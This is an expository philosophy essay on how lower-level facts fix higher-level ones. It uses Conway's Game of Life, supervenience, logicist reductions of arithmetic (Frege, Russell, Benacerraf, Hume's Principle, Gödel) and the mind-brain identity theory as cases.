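# Reductive and Nonreductive Determination of Higher-Level Facts, with Applications to Emergence and AI Systems

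## What it means for lower-level facts to fix higher-level facts

Determinationism is the thesis that the facts at a lower level, such as those about the molecules in a gas, fix all the facts at some higher level, such as those about its temperature. Higher-level facts are stated in the vocabulary of a whole or of a special science like biology or economics, and lower-level facts in the vocabulary of the parts or of a more basic science. Philosophers who accept the thesis disagree about why it holds. Reductive determinationists say that the higher-level facts or entities are lower-level ones. Nonreductive determinationists agree that the lower-level facts fix all the higher-level facts, but say that some higher-level facts are still distinct from every lower-level fact that fixes them.

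### A glider and its cells

The Game of Life is a toy universe that the mathematician John Conway devised and Martin Gardner popularised in *Scientific American* in 1970. It runs on a square grid, where each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Time advances in ticks. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, sets out the one rule that makes up its entire physics. If exactly two of a cell's neighbours are on, the cell keeps its present state at the next tick. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next tick, whatever its state now. Otherwise, it will be off.

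A glider is a pattern of five cells. In the frames below, "#" marks a cell that is on, and the window onto the grid stays put:

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

Anyone can check the frames against the rule. At tick 0, the cell in the second row and second column has five neighbours on, so it stays off. The cell at the left end of the row of three has one neighbour on, so it turns off. The cell just under the middle of that row has three, so it turns on. After four ticks, the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. LifeWiki's *Glider* gives the speed as c/4, where c is one cell per tick.

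It is very natural to say that the same glider has travelled southeast, even though cells can't move. Only one of the five cells that were on at tick 0 is on at tick 4, and if nothing gets in the way, none of the five is on at tick 8. Dennett describes the move from cells to gliders as a shift of ontology. At the cell level there is no motion, and the only individuals are cells in fixed places, while one level up there are persisting objects that move, collide and consume one another. The rule for cells has no exceptions, but generalisations about gliders hold only if no stray cells interfere. An example is the generalisation that a pattern called an "eater" consumes a glider in four ticks. Dennett leaves it as an exercise for the reader whether there really are gliders that move, or only patterns of cell state that move.

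Steinhart (2012), in *Ontology in the Game of Life*, asks what exactly a glider would be, without arguing for or against their existence. He first tries a region of the grid with the right shape, but all the cells in such a region might be off. Requiring the cells to be on gives a pattern that lasts only one tick, whereas gliders persist. A numbered sequence of patterns lasts longer, but its order comes from the numbering, which is outside the glider. Steinhart therefore links each pattern directly to the next. Such a chain could still join patterns from anywhere in space and time, so he adds that the links must run between consecutive ticks, then that the Life rule must turn each pattern into its successor, and finally that the patterns must belong to the glider's own repeating cycle of four shapes. This seventh definition makes a glider a set-theoretic object built from grid points, their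 on-or-off values, times and the rule.

A reductionist can identify the glider with this set, but it isn't obvious that this settles the matter. Steinhart himself places the set many levels above the grid. Also, a set could not have had different members, whereas it seems that this very glider could have met an eater a few ticks earlier and not lasted as long. Reductionists and nonreductionists can still agree that knowing which cells are on at which ticks, and by what rule, settles every question about where the gliders are.

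### Supervenience

Philosophers usually express this common ground with the word "supervenience". The higher-level facts supervene on the lower-level facts if the higher-level facts cannot differ without a difference in the lower-level facts. The lower-level facts that are supposed to fix the others are called the base. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* treats determination as the same relation stated in terms of the base, so that the base determines the higher-level facts if and only if sameness in the base guarantees sameness at the higher level. For example, a gas cannot change its temperature unless its molecules change their behaviour, but the molecules can rearrange themselves in countless ways without changing the temperature.

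The word "possible" matters in this definition. If the claim covered only duplicates that happen to exist in one world (weak supervenience), it might hold by accident, and it would not support a conclusion about what a duplicate would be like if there were one. Strong supervenience also covers duplicates in different possible worlds. Global supervenience compares whole worlds, which is necessary for some facts. For example, it takes the whole grid, not just a glider's own cells, to fix the fact that the glider is the only one on the grid.

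One also has to decide what the base includes. Two grids could match cell for cell throughout their history and still follow different rules, if the rules differ only for neighbourhoods that never occur (a lone glider, for example, never produces a cell with all eight neighbours on). On Steinhart's definition, the rule is part of what makes something a glider. Someone who says that "the cells" fix the gliders must therefore say whether the base includes the rule as well as the cell states.

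A reductionist and a nonreductionist can accept the same supervenience thesis, so supervenience alone does not favour either view. If higher-level facts are identical to lower-level facts, they trivially supervene on them, because one cannot differ without the other differing. Supervenience also does not imply that one level is more basic. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the length of a square's sides fixes its area, and its area fixes the length of its sides.

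### Determinationism and determinism

Determinationism is different from determinism, despite the similar name. *Determinism* (Keil, 2008) defines determinism as the doctrine that laws of nature and initial conditions uniquely fix the whole of world history. That doctrine concerns how earlier states fix later ones, whereas determinationism concerns how facts at one level fix facts at another, and both sets of facts may be about the same period of time.

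The Game of Life satisfies both determinism and determinationism, which makes them easy to confuse. Working out tick 4 from tick 0 relies on determinism, while reading off from the cells during ticks 0 to 4 that a glider was there relies on determinationism. Either can fail without the other. Suppose a coin toss after each tick decided whether some cell flips. The grid's past would no longer fix its future, but the cells would still fix the gliders. Now suppose a world of bodies and immaterial souls, where strict laws fix the later history of both from their joint beginnings, but the souls could have begun differently even if every body had been the same. That world is deterministic, but the facts about bodies do not fix the facts about souls.

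The term goes back at least to *Physicalism* (1975), where Hellman and Thompson wrote of "physical determinationism". They divided physicalism into the claim that basic physical objects exhaust everything concrete and the claim that the physical facts determine all other facts. They held that someone could accept both claims and still reject reductionism.

### Reducing entities and reducing facts

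Roughly, one thing reduces to another if it is nothing over and above the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* adds that reductionists are normally realists about what they reduce, so if thoughts reduce to brain states and brain states are real, thoughts are real too. This doesn't settle what sort of item a thing reduces to, and much of the dispute about determinationism depends on that.

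Entity reduction identifies a higher-level object, event, property or kind with a lower-level one. Fact reduction shows that a higher-level truth states the same fact as some lower-level truth, whether or not each of its terms names a lower-level entity. These labels are not established terms, but deRosset (2018) draws a closely related distinction in *The Nonreductivist's Trouble with Explanation*, using the sentence "Metabolism occurs in the cells of living organisms". He uses "identity reduction" for the claim that the biological fact this sentence expresses is identical to some physical fact. "Fact autonomy" is the denial of that claim. "Entity autonomy" is the further thesis that metabolism itself is a process distinct from every physical process.

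Since the two reductions can come apart, there are four combinations.

| Combination | Entity reduction | Fact reduction | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Type identity theory: pain is a kind of brain state, and being in pain is being in that state |
| Facts only | No | Yes | "The average family has 1.9 children" states a fact about how many children and families there are |
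| Entities only | Yes, for particular events | No | Token identity: each particular pain is a brain event, but the property of being a pain is not a brain property |
| Neither | No | No | Standard nonreductive views: metabolism and the fact that it occurs are both distinct from anything physical, though physical facts fix them |

The average family is the clearest case of reducing facts without reducing objects. "The average family has 1.9 children" means that the number of children divided by the number of families is 1.9, and the average family is not identical to any collection of real families. Rudolf Carnap's criterion of reduction, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism*, is that an object is reducible to others if "all statements about it can be transformed into statements about these other objects". This fits such cases well. Carnap presents it as a test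 for objects, but it tests statements, so a term can pass without naming anything. Someone might treat gliders in the same way. On this view, "the glider has moved" is true, but it means only that these cells were on at tick 0 and those cells at tick 4, and no object moved.

The position in the "entities only" row may commit its holders to further reduction. *Ontological Physicalism and Property Pluralism* (2000) argues that anyone who takes every concrete object, state and event to be physical, or to consist entirely of physical items, must also accept ontological reductionism, whether or not higher-level properties have effects of their own.

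For the last row, deRosset's case for the autonomy of metabolism rests on multiple realizability, the possibility that things share a higher-level property but have it through different lower-level properties. Metabolism could apparently occur under an alien physics, in creatures made of uniform stuff without particles. The physical processes that carry out metabolism in our world would all be absent there, so, on this argument, metabolism is not any of those processes. Disputes between reductive and nonreductive physicalists are usually about whether the special sciences deal in properties distinct from physical ones. But *Natural Properties and the Special Sciences* (2011) defends a nonreductive view without assuming that they do, so the "neither" row is the standard form of nonreductivism but perhaps not the only one.

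### From entities to facts, and why not back

On one widely held view, reducing objects and properties also reduces the facts they make up, because a fact consists of an object's having a property, and the object and property together determine which fact it is. We can write ⟨a, F⟩ for the fact that object a has property F. If a is identical to b, and F is identical to G, then ⟨a, F⟩ and ⟨b, G⟩ have the same constituents in the same arrangement, so they are the same fact. For example, if this pain is that brain event, and being a pain is being a brain event of type G, then the fact that this event is a pain is the fact that it is a brain event of type G.

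A higher-level fact is identical to a lower-level one only if all their corresponding constituents are identical. Token identity establishes that a = b but leaves the property F distinct from G, so ⟨a, F⟩ and ⟨b, G⟩ remain two facts about one event. A philosopher can therefore hold that all events are physical and still count some facts about them as irreducibly mental.

The converse inference, from reduced facts to reduced entities, fails because a term in a sentence may correspond to no constituent of the fact the sentence states, as the average family example showed. deRosset describes another way for it to fail, which is that one fact may have more than one analysis. The metabolism fact, for instance, might consist in metabolism's having the property of occurring in the cells of living organisms, or in the property of being a living organism having the feature that metabolism occurs in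 the cells of whatever has it. If such alternatives are legitimate, there could in principle be one whose constituents are all physical, and then the fact would be physical even though metabolism is not. What he calls standard nonreductivism needs an extra premise to exclude this, that the fact has no analysis except the one that mentions metabolism.

So showing that some higher-level entity is distinct from everything at the lower level does not yet show that any higher-level fact is distinct from every lower-level fact. A nonreductive determinationist who starts from the distinctness of metabolism or pain needs further premises, including the one about unique analysis, which is not obvious.

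### Eliminativism and dualism

Eliminativism is one of two further positions that fall outside determinationism of either kind. In deRosset's spectrum of views, straightforward eliminativism is the claim that the metabolism sentence is false. An eliminativist about gliders likewise says that there are none and that people who report them are mistaken. Both kinds of reduction, by contrast, keep the higher-level sentences true. The standard historical examples of elimination are demons and phlogiston, which later theories replaced without identifying them with anything. Some philosophers have classed replacement as a kind of reduction, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the classification is a matter of theoretical choice. The difference matters for determinationism because an eliminativist can consistently accept the bare formula of supervenience, because if there are no higher-level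 truths, none can vary. Determinationism therefore needs the added assumption that there are some higher-level truths to fix.

Dualists accept the higher-level truths but deny that the base fixes them. deRosset thinks the scientific record of the last four centuries has made dualism about biology "a dead letter". Dualism about consciousness is more viable, and its defenders appeal to the alleged possibility of zombies, creatures physically just like conscious people but without consciousness. If zombies are possible, two creatures can be physically identical but differ mentally, so supervenience fails.

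A dualist can, however, accept a claim that sounds very similar to determinationism. Suppose that fundamental laws, in addition to the laws of physics, tie each brain state to an experience. Then no two worlds that share all of our laws, including these, differ in experience without differing physically. The dualist can therefore affirm supervenience over that restricted range of worlds. But she denies that the physical facts alone fix the facts about experience, because without the linking laws the same brain states could have come with other experiences or with none. Determinationism is the stronger claim that the base is enough to fix the higher-level facts without any extra laws to connect the levels.

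## Logicism and the reduction of arithmetic to logic

Logicism is the view that arithmetic, and perhaps all of mathematics, reduces to logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principia Mathematica* (1996) divides it into the claim that every mathematical truth translates into a logical truth and the claim that every mathematical proof has a logical counterpart. Some logicists have identified numbers with logical objects, which is entity reduction. Others have rewritten sentences about numbers as sentences that mention no numbers, which is fact reduction. Logicism is a good case for distinguishing the two kinds of reduction because they ran into different problems.

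Supervenience is not much use for stating logicism, because the truths of arithmetic could not have been false and so trivially supervene on any facts, including facts about the weather. Someone who says that logic fixes arithmetic must mean something stronger, for example that the truths of arithmetic follow from logical laws and definitions.

### Frege's numbers and Russell's paradox

The German logician Gottlob Frege began by observing that a statement of number is about a concept. The same soldiers may be 1 army, 5 divisions, 25 regiments or 24,000 people, so "How many are there?" has no answer until someone supplies a concept to count by.

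Frege then needed a way to say that there are as many Fs as Gs without mentioning numbers. A waiter who lays one knife beside every plate knows that there are as many knives as plates without counting either. Two concepts F and G are equinumerous if some relation pairs each F with exactly one G and each G with exactly one F. Frege defined the number of Fs as the extension of the concept "equinumerous with F", where the extension of a concept is roughly the set of things that fall under it. On this definition, the number 2 contains every concept under which exactly two things fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* (1998) gives "author of *Principia Mathematica*" and "positive integer between 1 and 4" as examples of such concepts. The number 0 contains the concepts under which nothing falls, such as "not identical to itself". This is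 a plain case of entity reduction because Frege identified each number with a particular object.

Everything depended on extensions, and Frege's principle about them was Basic Law V. If we write εF for the extension of F, the law is:

εF = εG ↔ ∀x(Fx ↔ Gx)

In words, F and G have the same extension if and only if exactly the same things fall under both. This principle leads to a contradiction, although it looks harmless. Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the contradiction in 1902, as the second volume of Frege's main work was going to press. We can derive it as follows.

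1. For any condition on objects, there is a concept under which exactly the objects meeting that condition fall. Every concept has an extension, and extensions are objects.
2. Let "x ∈ y" (x is a member of y) mean that y is the extension of some concept under which x falls.
3. Suppose x ∈ εF. Then there is a concept G such that εF = εG and x falls under G. By Basic Law V, the same things fall under F and G, so x falls under F. Conversely, if x falls under F, then x ∈ εF by the definition in step 2. So x ∈ εF if and only if x falls under F.
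4. Let R be the concept "not a member of itself", and let r be its extension. By step 3, for every object x, x ∈ r if and only if x ∉ x.
5. Since r is an object, we can take x to be r. Then r ∈ r if and only if r ∉ r, which is a contradiction.

The usual diagnosis is that Frege had too many concepts and too few objects. By Basic Law V, concepts that differ in what falls under them have different extensions, and extensions are objects. But if there is a concept for every way of selecting objects, then two objects give four concepts (one for neither, one for each, one for both), three objects give eight, and even infinitely many objects give more concepts than there are objects to serve as their extensions. Frege proposed a repair in an appendix, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. V. Quine later showed that the repaired law would allow at most one object to exist,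 and Frege needed infinitely many numbers.

### Saying how many without naming a number

Fact reduction can do without extensions, at least in simple cases. Let "Mx" mean that x is a moon of Mars. Then we can write "Mars has exactly two moons" as:

∃x∃y(Mx ∧ My ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z(Mz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

That is, there is a moon x and a moon y, they are different, and any moon of Mars is one or the other. This sentence doesn't name the number 2, and only the moons have to exist for it to be true. *What Numbers Could Not Be* (Benacerraf, 1965) treats "There are seventeen lions in the zoo" in the same way. The only predicate in its version is "lion in the zoo", and quantifiers, connectives and identity signs replace "seventeen".

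Simple sums can be treated the same way. We can read "2 + 3 = 5" as the claim that, for any F and G, if there are exactly two Fs and exactly three Gs, and nothing is both, then exactly five things are F or G. This is a truth of logic. But in a universe of only nine objects, there could never be five Fs and five separate Gs, so "5 + 5 = 11", read this way, would be true because its "if" clause would never hold. One can reply that a truth of arithmetic must translate into a truth of logic, which holds in universes of every size, and that "5 + 5 = 11" does not, because it is false in larger universes.

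A further difficulty is that many sentences of arithmetic, such as "There are infinitely many primes," mention no particular number. Reducing these sentences to logic requires a way to translate general statements about numbers, and Alfred North Whitehead and Russell offered one.

### Classes as a way of speaking

Their method is easiest to see with phrases like "the present King of France". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Notation in Principia Mathematica*, "The present King of France is bald" means that there is one and only one present King of France, and he is bald. No part of the rewritten sentence corresponds to the phrase "the present King of France". This is a contextual definition, which only tells us how to rewrite whole sentences containing the phrase. An explicit definition would supply a replacement for the phrase wherever it occurs.

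Whitehead and Russell (1910), in *Principia Mathematica*, extended this treatment to classes. A propositional function is roughly what remains of a sentence when a variable takes the place of a name, as in "x is a moon". In modern notation, where {z | ψz} is the class of things that are ψ, their definition is:

f{z | ψz} =df ∃φ[∀x(φx ↔ ψx) ∧ f(φ)]

For Whitehead and Russell, to say that the class of moons is f is to say that some function φ is true of exactly the moons, and that φ is f. Like Frege, they took numbers to be classes of equinumerous classes, but this is not an entity reduction, because class terms disappear in translation. A sentence about the number 2 becomes a sentence about functions, which can be true even if no classes exist.

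It isn't clear how much this saves, since the translations still quantify over propositional functions. Frege complained in a letter of 1912 that he never knew whether Russell was speaking of a sign or of its content. Kurt Gödel complained in 1944 that Principia Mathematica does not state its grammar precisely enough to ensure that every sentence containing the defined terms has exactly one translation. This is a serious objection to a fact reduction, because if some arithmetical sentence has no translation, the fact it states remains unreduced.

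To avoid Russell's paradox, Whitehead and Russell adopted a theory of types. Functions of individuals form one type, functions of those functions form another, and no function can take itself as an argument. It then makes no sense to say that a class is, or is not, a member of itself. They also divided the functions of each type into orders, according to what their definitions quantify over. For example, "x has all the qualities that great generals have" quantifies over qualities, so it is of a higher order than "x is brave", although both apply to people.

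These restrictions blocked so much ordinary mathematics that Whitehead and Russell had to add further axioms. One was the axiom of reducibility, according to which every function is true of exactly the same things as some predicative function (a function of the lowest order that can take those arguments). They defined x and y as identical if every predicative function true of x is also true of y. Without the axiom, x and y could be identical in this sense even if some function of higher order were true of only one of them. They also needed the axiom for the real numbers, because the least upper bound of a set of reals would otherwise be of a higher order than the reals in the set.

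The axiom of infinity is that there are infinitely many individuals. Frege had obtained each new number by counting the numbers before it, but the theory of types makes these numbers differ in type, so they cannot all go into one class. Infinitely many individuals are therefore needed to obtain infinitely many numbers. If there were only nine individuals, no class of individuals would have ten or eleven members. Ten is the class of all ten-membered classes, so it would be empty. Eleven would be empty for the same reason, so 10 would equal 11.

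Many readers thought that neither the axiom of infinity nor the axiom of reducibility belonged to logic, because the number of individuals looks like an empirical question and reducibility seemed ad hoc. Whitehead and Russell replied that the main reason for accepting any such theory is "inductive", namely that ordinary mathematics follows from it. Although this may be a good reason to believe an axiom, Frege had hoped to explain our knowledge of arithmetic by deriving it from logic, and that explanation fails if we accept the axioms because they yield the arithmetic we already believe. And if the axiom of infinity is not a logical truth, the base that fixes arithmetic on this account consists of logic together with a fact about how many things there are.

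### Which set is the number two?

Set theorists can still offer an entity reduction that avoids Frege's contradiction. They can't use Frege's own numbers, because, as Benacerraf notes, no consistent theory with the standard apparatus of set theory has a class of all seventeen-membered classes. So they pick a single set for each number. Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann picked differently:

| Number | Zermelo | Von Neumann |
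| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {{∅}} | {∅, {∅}} |
| 3 | {{{∅}}} | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} |
| Successor of n | {n} | n ∪ {n} |

Here ∅ is the empty set. Each of Zermelo's numbers after 0 has the previous number as its only member, while each of von Neumann's has all the earlier numbers as members. So 0 is a member of 2 on von Neumann's account, but not on Zermelo's.

Benacerraf imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, whose logicist parents teach them set theory first and only later tell them which sets other people call "numbers". Ernie learns von Neumann's sets and Johnny learns Zermelo's. Both can prove the ordinary laws of arithmetic, and both can count, since each can prove that a set has n members if and only if its members pair off with the numbers from 1 to n. But Ernie thinks that 3 is a member of 17, and Johnny disagrees. They ask people who have used numbers all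 their lives, but this doesn't settle the question.

The number 2 can't be both {{∅}} and {∅, {∅}}, because the first has one member and the second has two. Benacerraf argues that if 2 is one of them, there must be some reason to think so, and nothing in arithmetic or counting provides one. He rejects the view that 2 is one of these sets but nobody could ever know which. He concludes that 2 is neither of them, and that numbers are not sets at all. He adds that Gaisi Takeuti has reduced a standard set theory to a theory of ordinal numbers. If reducing one theory to another were enough to show that the objects of the first are objects of the second, sets would be numbers just as much as numbers would be sets.

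The premise most open to challenge is that nothing favours one choice of sets over another. Avron and Grabmayr (2023), in *Breaking the Tie*, reject it and argue that von Neumann's sets are superior to Zermelo's, partly on the basis of mathematical practice. Steinhart, in *Why Numbers are Sets*, also concludes that the natural numbers are von Neumann's sets. His standard reasons include that each number is the set of all smaller numbers and that the definition still works well when the series is extended into the infinite. These are good reasons to adopt von Neumann's definition, but they do not obviously show that people who counted sheep long before set theory were talking about his sets. Benacerraf does not object to identifying 3 with a set for the purposes of a theory, but he denies that anyone who does so has discovered what 3 was all along. A reductionist could instead say that "2"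 is indeterminate between the candidate sets, but then 2 is not any particular set.

### Structuralism

Benacerraf himself holds that arithmetic is about a structure that many series share, which Giuseppe Peano's five axioms describe. The axioms are: 0 is a number; the successor of any number is a number; no two numbers have the same successor; 0 is not the successor of any number; and if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with that property also has it, then all numbers have it. Russell (1919) points out in *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* that the numbers from 100 onwards satisfy all five axioms if "0" means 100. So does the series 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, if "successor" means half. He calls any series that satisfies the axioms a progression.

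Russell thought this left something out, because we want numbers to apply to common objects, as when we say we have ten fingers and two eyes. But as Ernie and Johnny show, people can count with different progressions and get the same results. Benacerraf requires only that one can always work out which of two items in the series comes first. On his view, to be the number 3 is just to come after 2, 1 and possibly 0, and before 4, 5 and so on.

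A structuralist can therefore read a sentence of arithmetic as being about all progressions at once. "2 + 3 = 5" means that in any series that satisfies the axioms, adding the item in the 2 position to the item in the 3 position gives the item in the 5 position. "0 is a member of 2" is true in some progressions and false in others, so no arithmetical fact is left for Ernie and Johnny to disagree about. Benacerraf ends by saying that "there are no such things as numbers", although there are still at least two primes between 15 and 20. This is fact reduction without entity reduction, as with the average family. (Other structuralists take the positions in the structure to be objects in their own right, but these are not sets either.)

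Structuralists still need to assume that there are infinitely many things, or at least that there could be. If there were no progressions, every claim about all progressions would be trivially true, including the structuralist interpretation of "5 + 5 = 11".

### Hume's Principle

Neo-logicists, whose revival of Frege's programme the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstractionism in Mathematics* credits to Crispin Wright and Bob Hale, try to get this infinity from a principle about numbers themselves. They drop extensions and Basic Law V and start with Hume's Principle, where #F is the number of Fs:

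#F = #G ↔ F and G are equinumerous

This principle has the same form as Basic Law V, but it is consistent, because concepts that differ in what falls under them may share a number. We can check this with a simple model. Let the only objects be 0, 1, 2 and so on. If exactly n things fall under F, let #F be the object n + 1, and if infinitely many do, let #F be 0. Any two infinite collections of these objects can be paired off one to one, so #F and #G are the same object exactly when F and G are equinumerous.

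Frege's theorem is that Peano's axioms follow from Hume's Principle in second-order logic, which has variables for concepts as well as for objects. Frege defines 0 as the number of things not identical to themselves. A number m immediately precedes n if there is a concept F and an object w falling under it such that n is the number of Fs and m is the number of Fs other than w. The natural numbers are 0 and everything that can be reached from it by repeatedly moving from a number to its immediate successor. In Frege's precise definition, x is a natural number if x is 0 or has every property that belongs to the immediate successors of 0 and passes from each thing to its immediate successors, so the axiom of induction follows almost immediately.

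Nothing precedes 0, because if something did, an object would fall under a concept whose number is 0. No two numbers have the same successor, because if there are as many Fs as Gs, this remains true after we take away one F and one G. To show that every number has a successor, Frege proves by induction that n precedes the number of numbers up to and including n. For example, 0, 1 and 2 are three numbers, so 2 precedes 3. This gives an endless series of numbers without an axiom of infinity. In 1993, Richard Heck showed that Frege's derivation of Peano's axioms needed Basic Law V only to derive Hume's Principle.

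Hume's Principle may not be a truth of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that second-order logic alone can be true in a domain with one object, whereas Hume's Principle requires infinitely many. A neo-logicist might say that "the number of knives is the number of plates" and "the knives and plates pair off" have the same content, and that the truth of the second guarantees that the first refers to something. It isn't obvious why, as a matter of meaning, a fact about knives and plates should imply that numbers exist. The principle's form doesn't justify it, since Basic Law V has the same form and is inconsistent. Neo-logicists call this the "bad company" problem.

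Frege had a different reason to be dissatisfied, now known as the Julius Caesar problem. Hume's Principle settles when the number of Fs is the number of Gs, but not whether the number of Fs is Julius Caesar. Frege thought someone who treats numbers as objects should be able to say which objects they are, which is why he had turned to extensions. Benacerraf rejects this demand. He thinks a question of identity makes sense only if both things belong to some common category, as when we ask whether x and y are the same lamppost or the same number. If he is right, Hume's Principle need not settle the question about Caesar. But then the neo-logicist has not reduced numbers to anything, and has at most reduced some facts about them.

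### Determination without proof

Peano's axioms don't specify which objects the numbers are, but in their second-order form they fix every truth of arithmetic. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that any two series satisfying the axioms have the same structure, a property of the axioms now called categoricity. The proof matches the zero of one series with the zero of the other, and whenever n is matched with n′, it matches the successor of n with the successor of n′. By induction, this reaches every item in both series and never matches one item with two. An arithmetical sentence that is true of one series is therefore true of the other. So for every sentence of arithmetic, either that sentence or its negation is true in all series that satisfy the axioms, and is therefore a consequence of them. For instance, the axioms settle whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes,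 whether or not anyone ever finds a proof.

The argument requires "any property" in the induction axiom to cover every possible selection of items from the series. If it covers only the properties expressible in the first-order language of arithmetic, the theorem fails, and some series satisfy the axioms but contain extra items beyond all the ordinary numbers.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 is about proof. A proof system is effective if a computer could check whether something is a proof in it. Gödel showed how to construct, for any effective system that includes basic arithmetic, an arithmetical sentence G that is true if and only if G has no proof in that system. Suppose that the system proves only truths. If it proved G, then G would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So it doesn't prove G, which means that G is true. Nor can it prove the negation of G, which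 is false. We can add G as a new axiom, but the enlarged system has an unprovable truth of its own. (Alfred Tarski proved the related result that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.)

Together, these theorems show that the second-order Peano axioms fix every arithmetical truth, in the sense that each truth is a consequence of the axioms, but that no sound and effective proof system proves them all. No such system captures all second-order consequences either, because one that did would prove every arithmetical truth from the axioms.

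A logicist who demands a proof of every arithmetical truth therefore demands too much. In 1903, Russell set out to show that all the propositions of pure mathematics are "deducible from a very small number of fundamental logical principles". If those propositions include every truth of arithmetic, no consistent, effectively specified set of principles is enough to prove them all, even if it includes Hume's Principle. This doesn't refute the more modest claim that every proof mathematicians actually give has a logical counterpart, since that claim doesn't imply that every truth has a proof.

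A logicist who demands only logical consequence is in a better position. Such a logicist can read each arithmetical sentence as a structuralist would, as the claim that it holds in every series satisfying the axioms. This claim is a truth of second-order logic if and only if the original sentence is true. Every arithmetical truth therefore translates into a logical truth, and no number has to be identified with a set.

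This requires a broad conception of logic. Quine objected that second-order logic is really set theory, and his objection has some force. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. There is a sentence of pure second-order logic that is a logical truth if and only if this hypothesis is true, which seems like more than logic alone should settle. Frege's question about how we know arithmetic also remains open, because a truth can follow from the axioms without our having any way to find out that it does.

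A nonreductionist can't conclude from Gödel's incompleteness theorem alone that arithmetical facts are distinct from logical ones. If a system can't prove the Gödel sentence G but can prove that G is equivalent to its translation into second-order logic, then it can't prove the translation either. G's unprovability therefore leaves open whether the two sentences state the same fact.

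## The identity theory and the reduction of minds to brains

The identity theory of mind is the view that mental states are states of the brain. Like Frege's theory of numbers, it is an entity reduction, but its supporters think that scientists can discover what pain is, as they discovered what lightning is, and that definitions or proofs could not establish the theory. Benacerraf's two boys, by contrast, could not have settled by observation which set is the number 2.

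The type version of the identity theory identifies kinds of mental state with kinds of brain state, whereas the token version identifies only individual mental events with individual brain events.

### Identity without translation

Place (1956), in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*, distinguishes two uses of "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition. Someone has to look at the table to learn that "His table is an old packing case" is true, even though both descriptions fit the same object. Place thinks consciousness is a brain process in this second sense.

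Statements about pains do not mean the same as statements about brains. People talked about their aches long before they knew about neurons, and there is no contradiction in supposing that someone has a pain while nothing is going on in his brain. This does not refute the identity theory, because a table can be an old packing case even though "table" and "packing case" differ in meaning. In *Sensations and brain processes*, Smart (1959) denies that his theory translates statements about sensations into statements about brains. He claims only that what people report when they report a sensation is in fact a brain process, in the strict sense of "is" in which 7 is the smallest prime greater than 5.

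According to Place, we accept that two sets of observations are observations of the same thing when the scientific account directly explains the everyday observations. We say that lightning is a motion of electric charges because charges moving through the atmosphere cause the visual stimulation that leads people to report a flash. Correlation alone is not enough. The tides correlate with the phases of the moon, but we don't identify the two, because the moon acts on the sea and not on the person who measures the sea's height. To show that consciousness is a brain process, neuroscientists would therefore have to explain people's reports of their experiences by what happens in their brains.

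Experiences could not be brain processes if they had all the features that people seem to ascribe to them. Someone may report a green after-image although nothing in her brain is green. Place thinks it is a fallacy to infer that she is describing a green object on an inner screen. He thinks she is saying that she has the sort of experience she normally has when she looks at a patch of green light. Smart adds that he identifies the experience of having an after-image, not the after-image itself, with a brain process.

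None of this shows that the identity theory is true. Smart admits that no experiment could decide between it and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes produce experiences that are distinct from them and have no effects. His main argument for the identity theory is that it is simpler. If sensations were something extra, there would have to be fundamental laws connecting them with arrangements of perhaps billions of neurons, whereas he expects fundamental laws to relate simple constituents. He compares the dualist to Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that the earth came into existence about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could refute Gosse, but he had to accept millions of facts about fossils without explanation. The force of this comparison depends on how many extra laws a dualist needs. If a few general laws covered every experience,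 dualism would leave far fewer facts unexplained than Gosse's geology did, although it would still be less simple than the identity theory.

### Smart's topic-neutral analysis

The objection Smart considers strongest is that identifying sensations with brain processes rules out non-physical processes but may still leave non-physical properties. We identify Venus as the Morning Star by one property and as the Evening Star by another. Similarly, someone who recognises a sensation without knowing that it is a brain process must recognise it by some property, such as its painfulness, and that property may not be physical.

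Smart therefore needs an account of sensation reports that does not imply that sensations have non-physical properties. He suggests that someone who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on in her that is like what goes on when she is awake, has her eyes open and sees an orange in good light. The words "something is going on" are topic-neutral, meaning that they leave open whether what is going on is physical. Similarly, a person can truly say that someone is in the room without knowing that it is the doctor, even though that someone and the doctor are the same person. Smart denies that he is translating sensation statements into statements about the brain, and his analysis is consistent with this because it doesn't mention the brain.

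It works only if people can notice that one thing is like another without being able to say in what respect, and Smart was not sure that they can. Also, many things go on in someone who sees an orange, including her breathing, and the analysis doesn't tell us which of them matters. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, offers a more definite topic-neutral description. On his view, everyday psychology associates each kind of mental state with a causal role. Pain, for example, is roughly the state that injuries typically cause and that typically makes people wince and try to get away. This gives him an argument for identity:

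1. Pain is the state that occupies the pain role (by the meaning of "pain").
2. Brain state N is the state that occupies the pain role (by neuroscience).
3. Therefore, pain is brain state N.

Here the conclusion follows from the premises without an appeal to simplicity, so a dualist has to reject one of the premises, for example by saying that "pain" means something with a certain feel, whatever its causes and effects.

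### From identity to determination

If pain is N, then the facts about N fix the facts about pain, because whatever is true of a thing is true of it under any name. "Ann was in pain at noon" then implies "Ann was in N at noon", and "The pain made Ann drop the pan" implies "N made Ann drop the pan". If Beth is physically just like Ann, either both are in N or neither is, so either both are in pain or neither is.

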